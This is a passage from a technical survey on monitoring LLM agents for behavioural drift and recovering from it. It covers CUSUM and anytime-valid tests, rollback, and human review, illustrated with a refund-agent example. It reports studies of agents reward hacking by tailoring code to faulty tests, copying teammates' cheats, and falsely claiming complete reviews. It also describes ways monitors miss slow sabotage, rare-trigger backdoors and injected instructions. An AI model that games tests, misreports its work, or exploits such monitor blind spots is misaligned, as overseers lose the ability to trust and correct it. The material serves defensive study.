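The reference should differ from the current agent only in the change under study. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained small open models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, to see whether they became misaligned on other topics. Training on correct advice alone lowered a Llama model's refusal rate on harmful requests by 19 percentage points. Compared with the untrained model, this drop would have looked like an effect of the harmful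 advice, so Kaplan used the model trained on correct advice as the reference. If the shop changes its model and its prompt on the same day, it should also run the new model with the old prompt to separate the two effects.

When a language model scores the sessions, this judge needs a baseline too, because its provider may update it. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes using a fixed set of answers that people have already scored. The current judge rescores one of them after every few live items. Since these answers never change, a lasting shift in their scores must come from the judge. Li tested this with a stricter scoring prompt, which lowered most scores and so looked like a real decline in the product. The method correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs on one dataset.

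### Frozen and rolling baselines

A rolling baseline can follow slow drift indefinitely, as the 18-week example showed, while a frozen one can raise alarms over legitimate changes. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) simulated five agents that taught each other the answers to 50 questions, including ten whose answers changed over time. As the agents learned the new answers, the detector raised repeated alarms with a frozen baseline but few with a rolling baseline of 200 steps.

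The researchers then made one agent answer up to 75% of questions with a meaningless reply. With a rolling baseline, the detector caught this when the sabotage built up over 10 steps, but largely missed it when the build-up took 800 steps, even though the other agents' accuracy fell and stayed low. Even a sudden change is detectable only for a limited time, because the alarm rate returns to normal once the whole window consists of changed behaviour.

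Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can both accept all legitimate learning and catch every slow attacker. A written rule eases this conflict, because a refund without a "yes" is wrong even if such refunds became common gradually. So the shop can use a rolling baseline for the topics customers raise and a frozen baseline for conduct that should never change.

Intended changes need a record, or the frozen baseline will flag them. Suppose the shop extends the confirmation rule to exchanges on March 1. It could proceed as follows:

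1. Record the date, the new prompt version, the conduct that should change and the person who approved it.
2. Run the old and new versions on the fixed test tasks, and read every task whose outcome differs. Only exchanges should.
3. Correct the expected outcomes for exchanges and start a new baseline for them from March 1.
4. Leave the refund baseline alone, and keep the old exchange baseline in case the shop reverses the change.

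Muting all alarms for a week would hide any accidental damage to refunds, although it would be easier. A general tolerance has a similar problem. The test by Richter and colleagues can ignore differences up to a chosen size, which they set in one experiment to the difference caused by changing the model's sampling settings. This suppresses trivial alarms, but it limits only the size of a change, so a tolerance wide enough to allow the new exchange rule might also allow some unconfirmed refunds.

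### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 1% of the agent's turns are drifted, and the detector flags 80% of those turns and 15% of normal ones. In 1,000 turns, it flags 8 of the 10 drifted turns and about 149 of the 990 normal ones. Only 8 of these roughly 157 alarms, about 5%, are real. For at least half of the alarms to be real, the detector could flag at most about 0.8% of normal turns.

One remedy is to wait for several flags in a row. The table below is based on the assumption that flags occur independently. The share of real alarms is also based on the assumption that each block of turns is either wholly drifted (1% of blocks) or wholly normal.

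| Flags in a row | Real alarms | Mean turns from drift to alarm | Mean turns between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.3 | 7 |
| 2 | 22% | 2.8 | 51 |
| 3 | 61% | 4.8 | 347 |
| 4 | 89% | 7.2 | 2,323 |

When the detector requires three flags to raise an alarm, most alarms are real, but the agent acts for nearly five turns on average before anyone intervenes. This rule also misses any drift that lasts only one or two turns.

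The improvement shrinks if false flags cluster. An unusual customer may trigger the detector throughout a conversation even though the agent does nothing wrong. If a flagged normal turn has a 60% chance of being followed by another flag, three flags in a row occur in 5.4% of normal blocks instead of 0.3%, and only about 9% of alarms are real. The shop should therefore measure false alarms on whole recorded conversations in their original order.

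### Adding up evidence with CUSUM

Waiting for three flags in a row wastes evidence, since two flags, a pass and two more flags would not raise an alarm. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, keeps partial evidence. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, a survey of the field, describe the procedure, which Page introduced in 1954:

1. Score each observation by the logarithm of how much more likely it is after the change than before it. A flagged turn scores ln(0.80/0.15) = 1.67, and an unflagged one scores ln(0.20/0.85) = −1.45.
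2. Add the score to a running sum, and reset the sum to zero if it becomes negative: Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + score), with W₀ = 0.
3. Raise an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold b.

Suppose that, over eight turns, the detector flags turns 2, 4, 5, 7 and 8 and passes the rest. The sum after each turn is 0, 1.67, 0.23, 1.90, 3.58, 2.13, 3.80 and 5.48. With b = 5, the alarm comes at the eighth turn, although the detector never flagged three turns in a row. Without the reset in step 2, a long normal period would push the sum far below zero, and later drift would take much longer to raise an alarm.

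The threshold b controls the average time between false alarms. If the scores are correct and the observations independent, setting b to ln γ makes that average at least γ turns. For b = 10, this guarantees an average of at least about 22,000 turns, and a direct calculation for this example gives about 57,000. After drift begins, the sum rises by 0.8 × 1.67 − 0.2 × 1.45 = 1.05 per turn on average, so it should take about 10/1.05 = 9.5 turns to reach the threshold. The direct calculation gives 9.4. A rule that raises an alarm after five flags in a row is worse on both measures, with a mean delay of 10.3 turns and a false alarm about every 15,500 turns.

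False alarms become rarer much faster than the delay grows. Doubling the guaranteed time between them requires raising b by ln 2 ≈ 0.69, which adds only about two thirds of a turn to the shop's delay.

The usual measure of detection speed is the worst-case mean delay, which is the average delay after a change, assuming the least favourable starting point. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) explains that for CUSUM this starting point is a sum of zero, the lowest value the sum can take. An operator can therefore estimate this mean by simulating drift from the first turn. Individual delays can be much longer.

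### What the guarantee assumes

According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the work of the statistician Gary Lorden, Lorden proved in 1971 that CUSUM is asymptotically optimal. As the required time between false alarms grows, the ratio of CUSUM's worst-case mean delay to the smallest that any rule meeting the requirement can achieve approaches one. Later proofs showed that CUSUM is exactly optimal for any required time. The classical theorem assumes that the observations are independent and that the signal switches once from one fixed distribution to another, both of which the operator knows.

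Agents break all of these assumptions to some degree. The distribution before drift can be estimated from approved sessions, but it changes with the seasons. Nobody knows in advance how often the detector will flag turns after a drift, and if that rate is too low, the CUSUM sum can fail to rise on average. With the scores above, it rises on average only if the detector flags more than 46% of turns. A subtle drift that doubles the flag rate from 15% to 30% leaves the sum falling on average, so an alarm depends on a chance run of flags. With b = 10, that typically takes hundreds of turns.

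The shop can design for the smallest change worth catching. If it assumes a drifted rate of 30%, a flag scores 0.69 and a pass −0.19, and the sum rises once the detector flags more than 22% of turns. This design responds more slowly to large changes. Xie and colleagues describe variants that consider many possible drifted rates at once, but these generally need more computation because they cannot update a single running sum.

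Some work on agents uses CUSUM and states the conditions its guarantees depend on. *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI* (2026) proposes applying CUSUM to a behavioural divergence score, and notes that the optimality theorem requires the increments to be true log-likelihood ratios. A raw divergence score generally isn't one. *Trivium* (2026) assumes a minimum detectable change in the signal and derives a bound on detection delay that grows as this minimum shrinks. *Many Steps into One* (2026) points out that analyses of CUSUM with wrong distributions usually assume that the sum still rises after the change, which a subtle drift can prevent.

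Assuming the wrong distribution can delay detection. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) used CUSUM to detect when a model starts making things up. One version assumed that 33 features had bell-shaped distributions. Because this assumption did not fit, that version took 41 tokens to raise the alarm, far more than the theoretical minimum.

The independence assumption fails because an agent reads its own earlier output. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, recommends treating an agent's work as a dependent process in which prompts, tool results and user feedback affect later steps. CUSUM extends to such data if the operator replaces each probability with one conditional on all earlier observations. This version is asymptotically optimal under certain conditions, but few operators could specify those conditional probabilities for an agent.

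### Looking at a dashboard every day

Many teams use a simpler method, plotting a score and running an ordinary significance test whenever new data arrive. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the team fixes the sample size in advance and tests once. With 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The chance rises more slowly when the tests use overlapping data, but *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) warns that any fixed-sample test repeated on an unlimited stream will eventually raise a false alarm, even if the model never changes.

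Li ran a rolling test at the 5% level on the scores of the human-rated answers, repeating it at every new observation. The test raised a false alarm on 75% of streams without drift in one dataset and 67% in the other. In the first dataset, it also raised an alarm before the planted change in 16 of 60 runs, so counting every alarm as a detection would have made the test look faster than it was.

An anytime-valid test keeps its error rate no matter how often the team checks it. The team bets against the claim that nothing has changed, starting with a wealth of 1. In the shop, wealth could be multiplied by 2.7 after a flagged turn and by 0.7 after an unflagged one. If the detector still flags 15% of turns, the average multiplier is 0.15 × 2.7 + 0.85 × 0.7 = 1, so wealth does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 1/20, or 5%. The team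 can check after every turn and raise an alarm when wealth reaches 20. If drift begins and the detector flags two turns, passes one and flags two more, wealth goes to 2.7, 7.3, 5.1, 13.8 and 37.2, which triggers an alarm on the fifth turn.

This guarantee is stronger than CUSUM's, which only makes false alarms rare on average. However, a fixed bet loses wealth while there is no drift. After 100 typical normal turns, wealth in this example is about 0.0000002, and the test then needs roughly 25 turns of drift to raise an alarm instead of 4. Practical tests reduce this loss by learning the size of the bet from past data, so they bet little while the signal is stable. An operator can also restart the bet regularly, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

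Bhardwaj and colleagues use a similar test to certify agents' reliability, and emphasise that it does not require independent observations. In the shop, the chance of a flag only has to stay at or below 15% at every turn, given everything before it. False flags that come in clusters still violate this condition, because one flag raises the chance of the next above 15% even when there is no drift. Placing one bet per conversation instead of one per turn would help.

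Li's anytime-valid test raised false alarms on 3% of streams without drift. When Li replaced the judge with a newer model that scored slightly more leniently, the test detected the change in 97% of runs on one dataset and 83% on the other. Page–Hinkley, a classical method related to CUSUM, also kept false alarms low after calibration on separate streams, but detected the change in only 8% and 40% of runs. Li's test still needed about 500 items to detect this small change, which would be far too slow for a shop that wants to stop unconfirmed refunds.

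### A protocol for testing the detector

A formal guarantee about false alarms doesn't show that a detector catches the drift that matters. A useful test has these steps:

1. Label recorded sessions and divide them into a tuning set and a test set. Keep each customer's sessions in one set, because turns from the same conversation resemble each other.
2. Fix the baseline, signal and threshold before opening the test set.
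3. Run the detector on an unchanged agent and count false alarms.
4. Plant drifts of several kinds, such as a rule missing from a summary, a false memory, an injected instruction and a different model version.
5. Vary the speed and size of each drift. The agent might skip confirmation in every case from one turn onward, or in 1% of cases at first and 50% a month later.
6. Add harmless changes, such as January's wave of returns, and count the alarms they cause.
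7. Report the detection rate and the spread of delays separately for each kind of drift.
8. Repeat the test after every change to the model, the prompts or the scorer.

Nautilus Compass lacked the separation in steps 1 and 2 when Wang turned errors on the test prompts into new examples for the detector. Gupta and colleagues offer a simple method for step 6, which is to change the mix of categories in a set of texts by a series of controlled amounts and see how strongly the detector reacts to each amount of data drift.

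Kaplan's study is a good model for steps 3 to 5. To measure noise, Kaplan asked 40 versions of the models every question twice. On questions about self-interest, the two rounds typically differed by about 3 percentage points although nothing had changed. Kaplan then trained models on sets in which between 0% and 100% of the medical advice was harmful, and calculated the smallest drift that the test would detect 80% of the time. With 30 base questions, each in six wordings, that minimum ranged from about 3 to 11 points on self-interest, depending on the model and its settings. Halving the minimum would take four times as many base questions. Adding more wordings of the same questions would help less, because their answers are correlated.

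Separate results for each behaviour and topic matter because an average can hide a serious failure. In Kaplan's preliminary run, the overall score across seven kinds of behaviour did not change, although self-interest changed clearly. Li planted a mild decline in one topic and one quality rating. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected it, even when the strong judge scored 30% of the items, but one that tested each topic separately detected it in some runs.

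*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows why step 8 is necessary. The study developed drift rules on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to two other models. A CUSUM rule caught 6 of 18 drifting conversations with Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. A simpler threshold rule caught 11 and 16, respectively, but also fired on 6 and 3 of the 12 conversations without drift. Reporting delays by turn exposes faults such as the built-in lag in the study's monitor, which could not raise an alarm before turn 40, although the first planted change came at turn 34.

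### What a pass leaves open

A small test leaves the detector's miss rate uncertain. If the detector catches all 20 planted drifts of one kind, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. If it catches all 60 out of 60, that upper limit falls to about 5%. Both figures apply only to drifts like the planted ones.

A pass also applies only to the settings tested. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B, a model that can reason before it answers, on a set in which 75% of the advice was harmful. With reasoning on, its answers about self-interest were within 2 percentage points of the reference, too close to tell apart. With reasoning off, it gave the aligned answer 30 points less often. An operator who turns reasoning off to save money could expose drift that an earlier test missed, so the test should cover both settings.

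The agent may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Two language models rated Kaplan's questions 6 out of 7, on average, for resemblance to a test. Drift was no smaller on the questions that looked most like tests, but Kaplan could not rule out an effect. The shop can reduce the risk by basing its mock requests on real conversations.

A detector that looks for a general shift can miss a narrow one. Richter and colleagues state that their test is not designed for isolated changes such as backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only after a particular trigger. Suppose the refund agent skips confirmation only for gift cards worth more than $500, and such a request arrives once in 5,000 turns. Even if the detector flags every such payment, the CUSUM statistic with b = 10 will usually return to zero long before the next one arrives.

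## Acting on an alarm: reminders, resets, rollback and human review

An alarm does not correct the agent or undo what it has already done. What to do next depends on the cause of the drift and on whether the agent has changed anything outside its context. The table starts with interventions that affect only what the model reads and ends with those that affect the outside world or hand the decision to a person.

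| Intervention | What it changes | In the shop | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Adds text to the context | Restate the confirmation rule | Earlier violations in the context |
| Reset | Clears the context | Start again from the system prompt | False notes in memory, and payments |
| Memory repair | What the agent will retrieve later | Delete the note that regular customers needn't confirm | The current context, and payments |
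| Rollback | Returns the context, and sometimes files, to an earlier point | Go back to before the compaction | Payments and emails |
| Compensating action | The outside world | Cancel or reverse a refund | The cause of the drift |
| Human review | Who decides | Staff settle the case | Everything, until somebody acts |

### Three types of drift

El Hamraoui and colleagues classify drift by whether its cause is still present and whether the agent has made any writes, meaning changes to the outside world, since the drift began. Paying a refund or sending an email is a write, but looking up an order is only a read because it leaves the shop's records unchanged.

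- Type I is reading only, with a passing cause. The refund agent misreads an order number and looks up a stranger's orders. Clearing the conversation is enough, because the agent is unlikely to repeat the slip and has changed nothing outside.
- Type II is reading only, with a lasting cause. A product page contains a planted instruction to look up other customers' orders, and the agent obeys it. If the scaffold clears the conversation, the agent reads the page again and probably drifts again.
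- Type III includes at least one write. The agent pays a refund without a "yes". Clearing the conversation leaves the money where it is and also removes the agent's record of having paid.

When the cause persists, El Hamraoui and colleagues roll the conversation back and add a warning about the source. An operator who controls the source can remove it instead. For example, the shop can delete a false note from its own memory store, but it can't edit a supplier's website.

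Drift that includes a write can also have a lasting cause, which the classification does not record. If the note about regular customers led to several unconfirmed refunds, reversing the refunds would leave the note in place to cause another. So the shop should still look for a lasting cause after it finds the payments.

By the same paper's definition, a write is irreversible if the agent has no operation that restores the previous state using only information available at the time of recovery. Reversibility therefore depends partly on record-keeping. An agent that overwrites a delivery address can restore the old one only if a log or backup still holds it.

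### The recovery graph

El Hamraoui and colleagues turn this classification into a procedure with five steps, which they call a recovery graph. One small language model performs all five, with a different prompt for each:

1. Decide whether a single step of the agent's run served the task.
2. If it didn't, list the writes that succeeded and the reads that had nothing to do with the task.
3. If there were writes, name the applications involved, so that the program can fetch their documentation.
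4. Use the documentation to sort the writes into reversible and irreversible ones.
5. Either roll the conversation back to before the earliest drifted step or send a report to a person.

The procedure starts at the suspected onset and moves backwards through the run until it finds several acceptable steps in a row, then goes to the final decision. In the current version, any write leads to human review, so the sorting in step 4 affects only the report.

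The researchers trained the small model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for a correct output format and for content that a larger model judged sound. They tested it on 40 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday applications such as email and payments. In every run with drift, a planted instruction diverted the agent from its task, but the agent only read data. The scores are percentages of task goals completed.

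| Cause of drift | Agent | No drift | Drift without recovery | Recovery by the small model | Recovery by the agent's own model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing | GPT-4o | 35.3 | 0 | 27.5 | 32.5 |
| Lasting | GPT-4o | 42.5 | 0 | 35.0 | 45.0 |
| Lasting | GPT-4o-mini | 20.0 | 0 | 7.5 | 12.5 |

Recovery restored most of the performance GPT-4o lost to drift, but less than half of what GPT-4o-mini lost when the small model handled recovery. GPT-4o-mini often failed to use the warning about the source. Without training, the small model restored none of the lost performance in the test where the cause of drift was temporary. Differences of a few points mean little, because GPT-4o's score without drift was 35.3 in one test and 42.5 in the other.

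These results depend on an outside detector that supplies the suspected onset. The procedure searches backward from that step and never inspects later ones. In the shop's case, the agent paid unconfirmed refunds at steps 421, 430 and 440. If the detector correctly gives 421 as the onset, the search finds that payment and misses the other two.

Searching backward from the alarm at step 440 can still miss earlier violations. If the search stops after three acceptable steps, it flags the payment at 440, accepts the delivery questions at 439, 438 and 437, and stops before reaching the payments at 430 and 421. The search relies on drift being continuous, but drift is usually intermittent in an agent that has lost one rule, because most of its work doesn't involve that rule.

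The rollback point can also be too late. The compaction removed the confirmation rule at step 400, but the first drifted step was 421, so returning to step 420 would restore a context that already lacks the rule. The shop would have to roll back to a point before the compaction or restate the rule after the rollback.

El Hamraoui and colleagues leave reversing writes to future work, and their AppWorld tests exclude drift that involves writes. Training also helped their small model least at assessing reversibility, where the judge's score rose only from 0.72 to 0.78. They warn that the model may invent a reversing operation that the application doesn't offer.

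### What an alert does to the next answer

A reminder is the intervention that takes the least effort, and restating the approval rule in the inbox experiment reduced unapproved deletions. Wang tested less specific reminders, the alerts that Nautilus Compass adds to an agent's context. Six models from five companies each answered 20 prompts that invited a known mistake, once without the alert and once with it. A seventh model scored the answers from 0 to 1.

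| Measure | Without alert | With alert |
|---|---|---|
| Resists inventing past agreements | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Verifies before acting | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Refuses to write passwords into code | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Refuses destructive actions | 0.85 | 0.82 |

Only the improvement in resisting fabrication was statistically significant at the 0.05 level. Its p-value was about 0.03, which would not be significant after correcting for the four measures tested. The 120 comparisons also reuse the same 20 prompts, which weakens the evidence further. Wang, who developed Compass, describes the evidence as preliminary.

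The small decline in refusing destructive actions could be chance, but Wang suggests a plausible cause. An alert quotes the bad example that the prompt resembled, such as a proposal to delete a whole directory and rewrite it, and repeating the proposal may make it seem more familiar or acceptable. Most of the decline came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose score on this measure fell by 0.145.

Until someone tests differently worded alerts, it seems safer for an alert to state the desired action. The shop's scaffold could add "Ask the customer to confirm the amount and payment method, then wait for a yes" instead of quoting the refunds that went wrong.

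### Bad examples that stay in the context

A well-worded reminder still leaves the agent's earlier violations in its context. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gives evidence that such examples matter. In its 17 experiments, each coding agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, so no correct program could pass every test. The instructions told agents not to tailor code to the tests and to report a problem they couldn't solve as specified. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

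When gpt-5.6-luna agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When these agents worked in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% of those that saw the system accept a teammate's cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The effect depends strongly on the model, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat.

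Rejecting cheats gave limited protection against their spread. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. In another experiment, a note saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalised the cheater reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Vaid did not test whether deleting a rejected cheat from the record would stop the spread.

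The same problem can arise with only one agent. When the record presented an accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, agents copied it in 72 of 84 cases. The shop's agent has a similar record in its context, because the payment tool reports success after every unconfirmed refund. A reminder added below those reports leaves them in the context, so the agent may still follow the earlier pattern instead of the reminder.

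Clearing the conversation may therefore work better than adding to it. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat were given a new problem and an empty record in the same conversation, 70% of them cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were closer, at 39% and 32%. These results come from separate experiments, but they suggest that most of the influence came from the conversation rather than the notes.

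Warnings from honest teammates helped most before the system had accepted a cheat. After the same chat warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record had no label, compared with 82% when it marked the cheat as accepted. A note placed in the record made almost no difference. This gives operators a reason to stop a questionable action before the tool reports success.

Correcting only the agent that triggered the alarm may also not be enough. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. If several agents read the same case notes, the shop should check every one of those agents for unconfirmed refunds.

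### Rolling back the context and the files together

A rollback can remove bad examples without discarding all the useful work. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, a 2026 paper on rollback methods, treats recovery as a decision about when to review a run, where to resume it and what information to keep.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves an agent's context and working files together at every model call. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it picks an earlier checkpoint. The system restores the context and files from that checkpoint, then adds the agent's summary of the failed attempt. The researchers tested the system with GPT-5.4 on 82 long engineering tasks and removed one part of the system at a time.

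| Method | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Carry on without rollback | 62.2% |
| Full rollback | 87.8% |
| Rollback without restoring the context | 65.9% |
| Rollback without the summary | 51.2% |
| Rollback without restoring the files | 43.9% |

Restoring the context but not the files was much worse than not rolling back, probably because the agent then worked among changes it couldn't remember making. The shop creates the same mismatch when it clears a conversation after a payment. The summary also mattered, since agents without it could repeat the failed approach. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Wang's concern about alerts, because the summaries can explain why an approach failed and what to try instead, while a Compass alert quotes the mistake.

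One task shows why the choice of checkpoint matters. An agent had to repair a library and then catalogue image files, six of which were deliberately malformed for testing. It used a wrong setting that overwrote those six files. When the agent carried on, it created replacements that behaved correctly but had different contents. Starting over restored the originals but lost the finished repairs. Rolling back to just before the cataloguing step kept both the original files and the repairs, and the agent then completed the task.

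Bang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Recovery*, also found an advantage in going back only part of the way. They took desktop tasks that an agent had failed and restored the computer exactly to various earlier states. When few attempts were allowed, resuming from even a randomly chosen earlier step solved more tasks than starting again. When agents had to return to an earlier state themselves, poor recovery could make the run worse.

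In ordinary agent systems, a response to an error often leaves its cause in place. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. A deviation was flagged in 29 runs, and 34 runs included a response, usually a retry or a new plan. None of the responses fully removed the faulty belief or other bad state, though four removed part of it. A typical new plan changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem.

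Restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of those runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan, task description or stopping rule that the restored agent would have followed again. These figures are based on a language model's judgements. The sample also contains only failures, so it can't show how often recovery succeeds.

### Repeated payments and compensating actions

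AgentRewind can't undo effects outside the working files, and a rollback can make them worse. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) let an agent make a bank transfer, then restored it to a checkpoint from just before the transfer. The agent repeated the transfer in all 10 trials, and in none of the 10 trials without a restore. Payment services often recognise repeated requests by their reference number, but the restored agent generated a new number, so the simulated bank treated the request as a new transfer.

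A rollback can also restore approvals that the agent has already used. If the shop rolls its agent back to the moment after a customer's "yes", the agent has a valid-looking confirmation and no memory of having used it. Zheng and colleagues tested this with single-use approval codes. Both attempts to reuse a code succeeded when the server checked only that the code was genuine. A server that kept a list of used codes rejected every reuse.

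Zheng and colleagues propose keeping a log of irreversible actions and leaving it unchanged during a rollback. After a restore, a language model compares each new action with the log. If the agent tries to repeat a payment, the system returns the recorded result without paying again. If the recipient or amount has changed, the system blocks the payment until someone explicitly approves a new course of action. Zheng and colleagues had not yet tested this remedy, and the model could make mistakes in the comparison.

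An agent can also repeat a payment without any rollback. If the payment service completes a refund but its reply gets lost, the agent may assume the refund failed and try again. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) simulated such lost replies in 12 workflows, mainly with two small open models. Simple retries duplicated an action in 53% of trials. Attaching a fixed key to each request allows a service to recognise a repeat. The three services that checked these keys produced no duplicates, but the other nine did not check them, so the overall rate fell only to 45%.

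The safer response to a missing reply is to look up the refund in the payment service's records before trying again. If an unwanted refund went through, the shop needs a compensating action, such as cancelling it while it is pending or charging the customer again. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out that compensation works only if a suitable reversing operation exists and someone can reconstruct the earlier state. A new charge may fail if the customer's card has expired, and the shop can't take back an email the customer has already read.

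### Handing the decision to a person

Automatically reversing all three of the shop's unconfirmed refunds could create new errors. One customer wanted an exchange, but the other two may be happy with their refunds, so somebody has to ask them. While that person decides which refunds to reverse, the scaffold should hold further refunds, because an agent that keeps running can add cases faster than staff can settle them.

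In El Hamraoui and colleagues' design, the report to the human reviewer covers the original goal, the drifted step, the writes, the risk and a recommended action. A language model generates this report, so the reviewer also needs the original evidence. For each refund, that evidence is the order, the customer's timestamped messages and the payment log entry.

Asking a reviewer a specific question is more useful than asking them to check the agent's work in general. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite a study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident but missed hidden defects because they ran generic checks. The shop could ask its reviewer, "Did this customer agree to this amount and payment method before the payment at 14:05?"

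### Confirming that the agent has recovered

A signal that returns to normal is weak evidence of recovery. The shop's count of unconfirmed refunds also falls to zero on a day when nobody asks for a refund. A Compass score depends on the user's prompt, so it can return to normal at the next harmless request, regardless of what the agent does.

An agent's own account of its work can't replace an independent check. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite another study in which coding agents skipped files they were supposed to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, the agents claimed a complete review or didn't disclose that they had skipped files.

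Bang and colleagues use a stricter criterion for computer-use agents. The recovered state must look like the intended one, and replaying the same later actions from it must lead to the same successful outcome. The replay can reveal differences that don't appear on the screen, such as a changed settings file. Sah and colleagues check the services' records for missing and duplicate actions instead of relying on the agent's final answer.

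The shop can combine these ideas in the following procedure:

1. Suspend the payment tool. The agent can continue to answer questions about deliveries.
2. List every refund since the last independent check that the agent passed, using the payment service's records. Starting from the alarm would miss earlier cases. Staff, or a program separate from the detector, then compare each refund with the customer's stored messages.
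3. Settle the cases and read the payment records again. Each customer should have received the right amount exactly once.
4. Look for the cause directly. Check that the rule is in the text the model will receive, and search long-term memory, summaries and notes shared with other agents for anything that contradicts it.
5. Copy the restored agent and connect the copy to a mock payment tool. Replay the requests on which the agent drifted, along with new ones that use other payment methods. Judge the result by whether the mock tool received a payment call before the customer's "yes".
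6. Force a compaction in the copy and repeat the test, because the next summary may drop the rule again.
7. Reconnect the real payment tool, with staff approving each refund at first.

The number of approvals needed in the last step depends on how much remaining risk the shop accepts. As in the detector test, 60 independent cases without a failure only put an upper limit of about 5% on the true failure rate. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 refund requests without a violation, and the shop must restart the count if it changes the model or the prompt.

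## Whether detection can guarantee recovery

A drift detector cannot guarantee recovery on its own. It misses drift that doesn't change the signal it monitors, and even after a correct alarm, an intervention is still needed to remove the cause and the damage. Published guarantees of recovery depend on extra assumptions, usually that something pulls the agent's behaviour back after it drifts. The operator has to check whether these assumptions hold for a given agent.

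### What a guarantee could cover

The strongest guarantee is certain return, meaning that every time the agent drifts, its behaviour is acceptable again within a fixed number of steps. A weaker one allows a small probability of failure. Bhardwaj gives this version a precise form, called (p, δ, k)-satisfaction, for contracts with hard and soft rules. Let C_hard(t) and C_soft(t) be the shares of hard and soft rules that the agent obeys at step t. Over a session with steps 0 to T, the agent must meet two conditions:

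- P[C_hard(t) = 1 at every step t] ≥ p
- P[whenever C_soft(t) < 1 − δ, C_soft(t′) ≥ 1 − δ for some t′ between t and min(t + k, T)] ≥ p

Suppose the shop has 20 soft rules, such as keeping a polite tone, and sets p = 0.95, δ = 0.1 and k = 3. The agent must complete at least 95% of sessions without breaking a hard rule. Also in at least 95% of sessions, whenever it breaks more than two soft rules at once, it must get back to two or fewer within three steps.

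Only the soft condition concerns recovery. If the confirmation rule is hard, a single unconfirmed refund makes the session a failure, whatever the agent does next. The soft condition allows the agent to break the same two soft rules forever, because two violations are within the tolerance δ. It also allows the agent to break ten rules for three steps, comply for one step and repeat the cycle, which would leave it in violation three quarters of the time. An operator who wants lasting recovery must also require a minimum period of compliance.

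*AgentAssay* (2026), a paper on testing agents, describes (p, δ, k)-satisfaction differently, as a pass rate above p over k consecutive observations, with a drift score that stays below δ. Here k is a sample size rather than a deadline. An agent that passes 96 observations and then fails four in a row can satisfy this version with p = 0.95 and k = 100, even though it has not recovered.

A bound on average drift is even weaker. If 10 of 1,000 agents drift to a score of 1 and never recover, while the rest stay at 0, the average is only 0.01.

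| Guarantee | In the shop | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Certain return within k steps | Every lapse ends within three steps | Harm during those steps |
| Return within k steps with probability p | In 95% of sessions, every lapse ends within three steps | Lapses that never end in the other 5% |
| Average drift below a level | The average drift score stays under 0.1 | Individual agents that never return |

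All three concern only the agent's conduct, not the refunds that it has already paid.

### When sound and drifted agents produce the same signal

If a sound agent and a drifted one produce the same signal, a deterministic trigger must raise an alarm for both or for neither. Lowering the threshold enough to catch the drifted agent also causes a false alarm for the sound one. A trigger that decides partly at random has the same chance of firing for each, and a better classifier cannot help because its input is the same for both.

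Suppose one copy of the refund agent has the confirmation rule in its context and another has lost it. A monitor that watches only behavior can't tell them apart until someone requests a refund, and the drifted copy may pay it before the monitor detects the difference. A monitor that searches the context for the rule can tell them apart immediately. The argument therefore rules out guarantees only for monitors that rely on behavior.

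In *From Admission to Invariants*, Fernandez (2026) studies systems that check each action separately against fixed rules. He proves that no function of the rule checker's output can determine whether a run is still within approved behaviour if that behaviour includes requirements on the whole run, such as the proportion of actions that only read data. The proof uses two runs that pass every check, one within approved behaviour and one outside it.

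The theorem holds only if at least one run obeys every individual rule but still falls outside the approved behaviour. Its printed statement omits this premise. If approval meant only obeying those rules, the checker would identify drift perfectly.

Fernandez illustrates the theorem with a simulated agent that had six tools. Safe reads and queries made up 72% of its actions in the first 50 steps but only 26% in the last 50, when 70% were writes and sends of moderate risk. The rule checker reported no violation in either period. However, none of the six tools was on the forbidden list, so the simulation could not have produced a violation of that rule. The simulation does not show how often real rule checkers miss drift.

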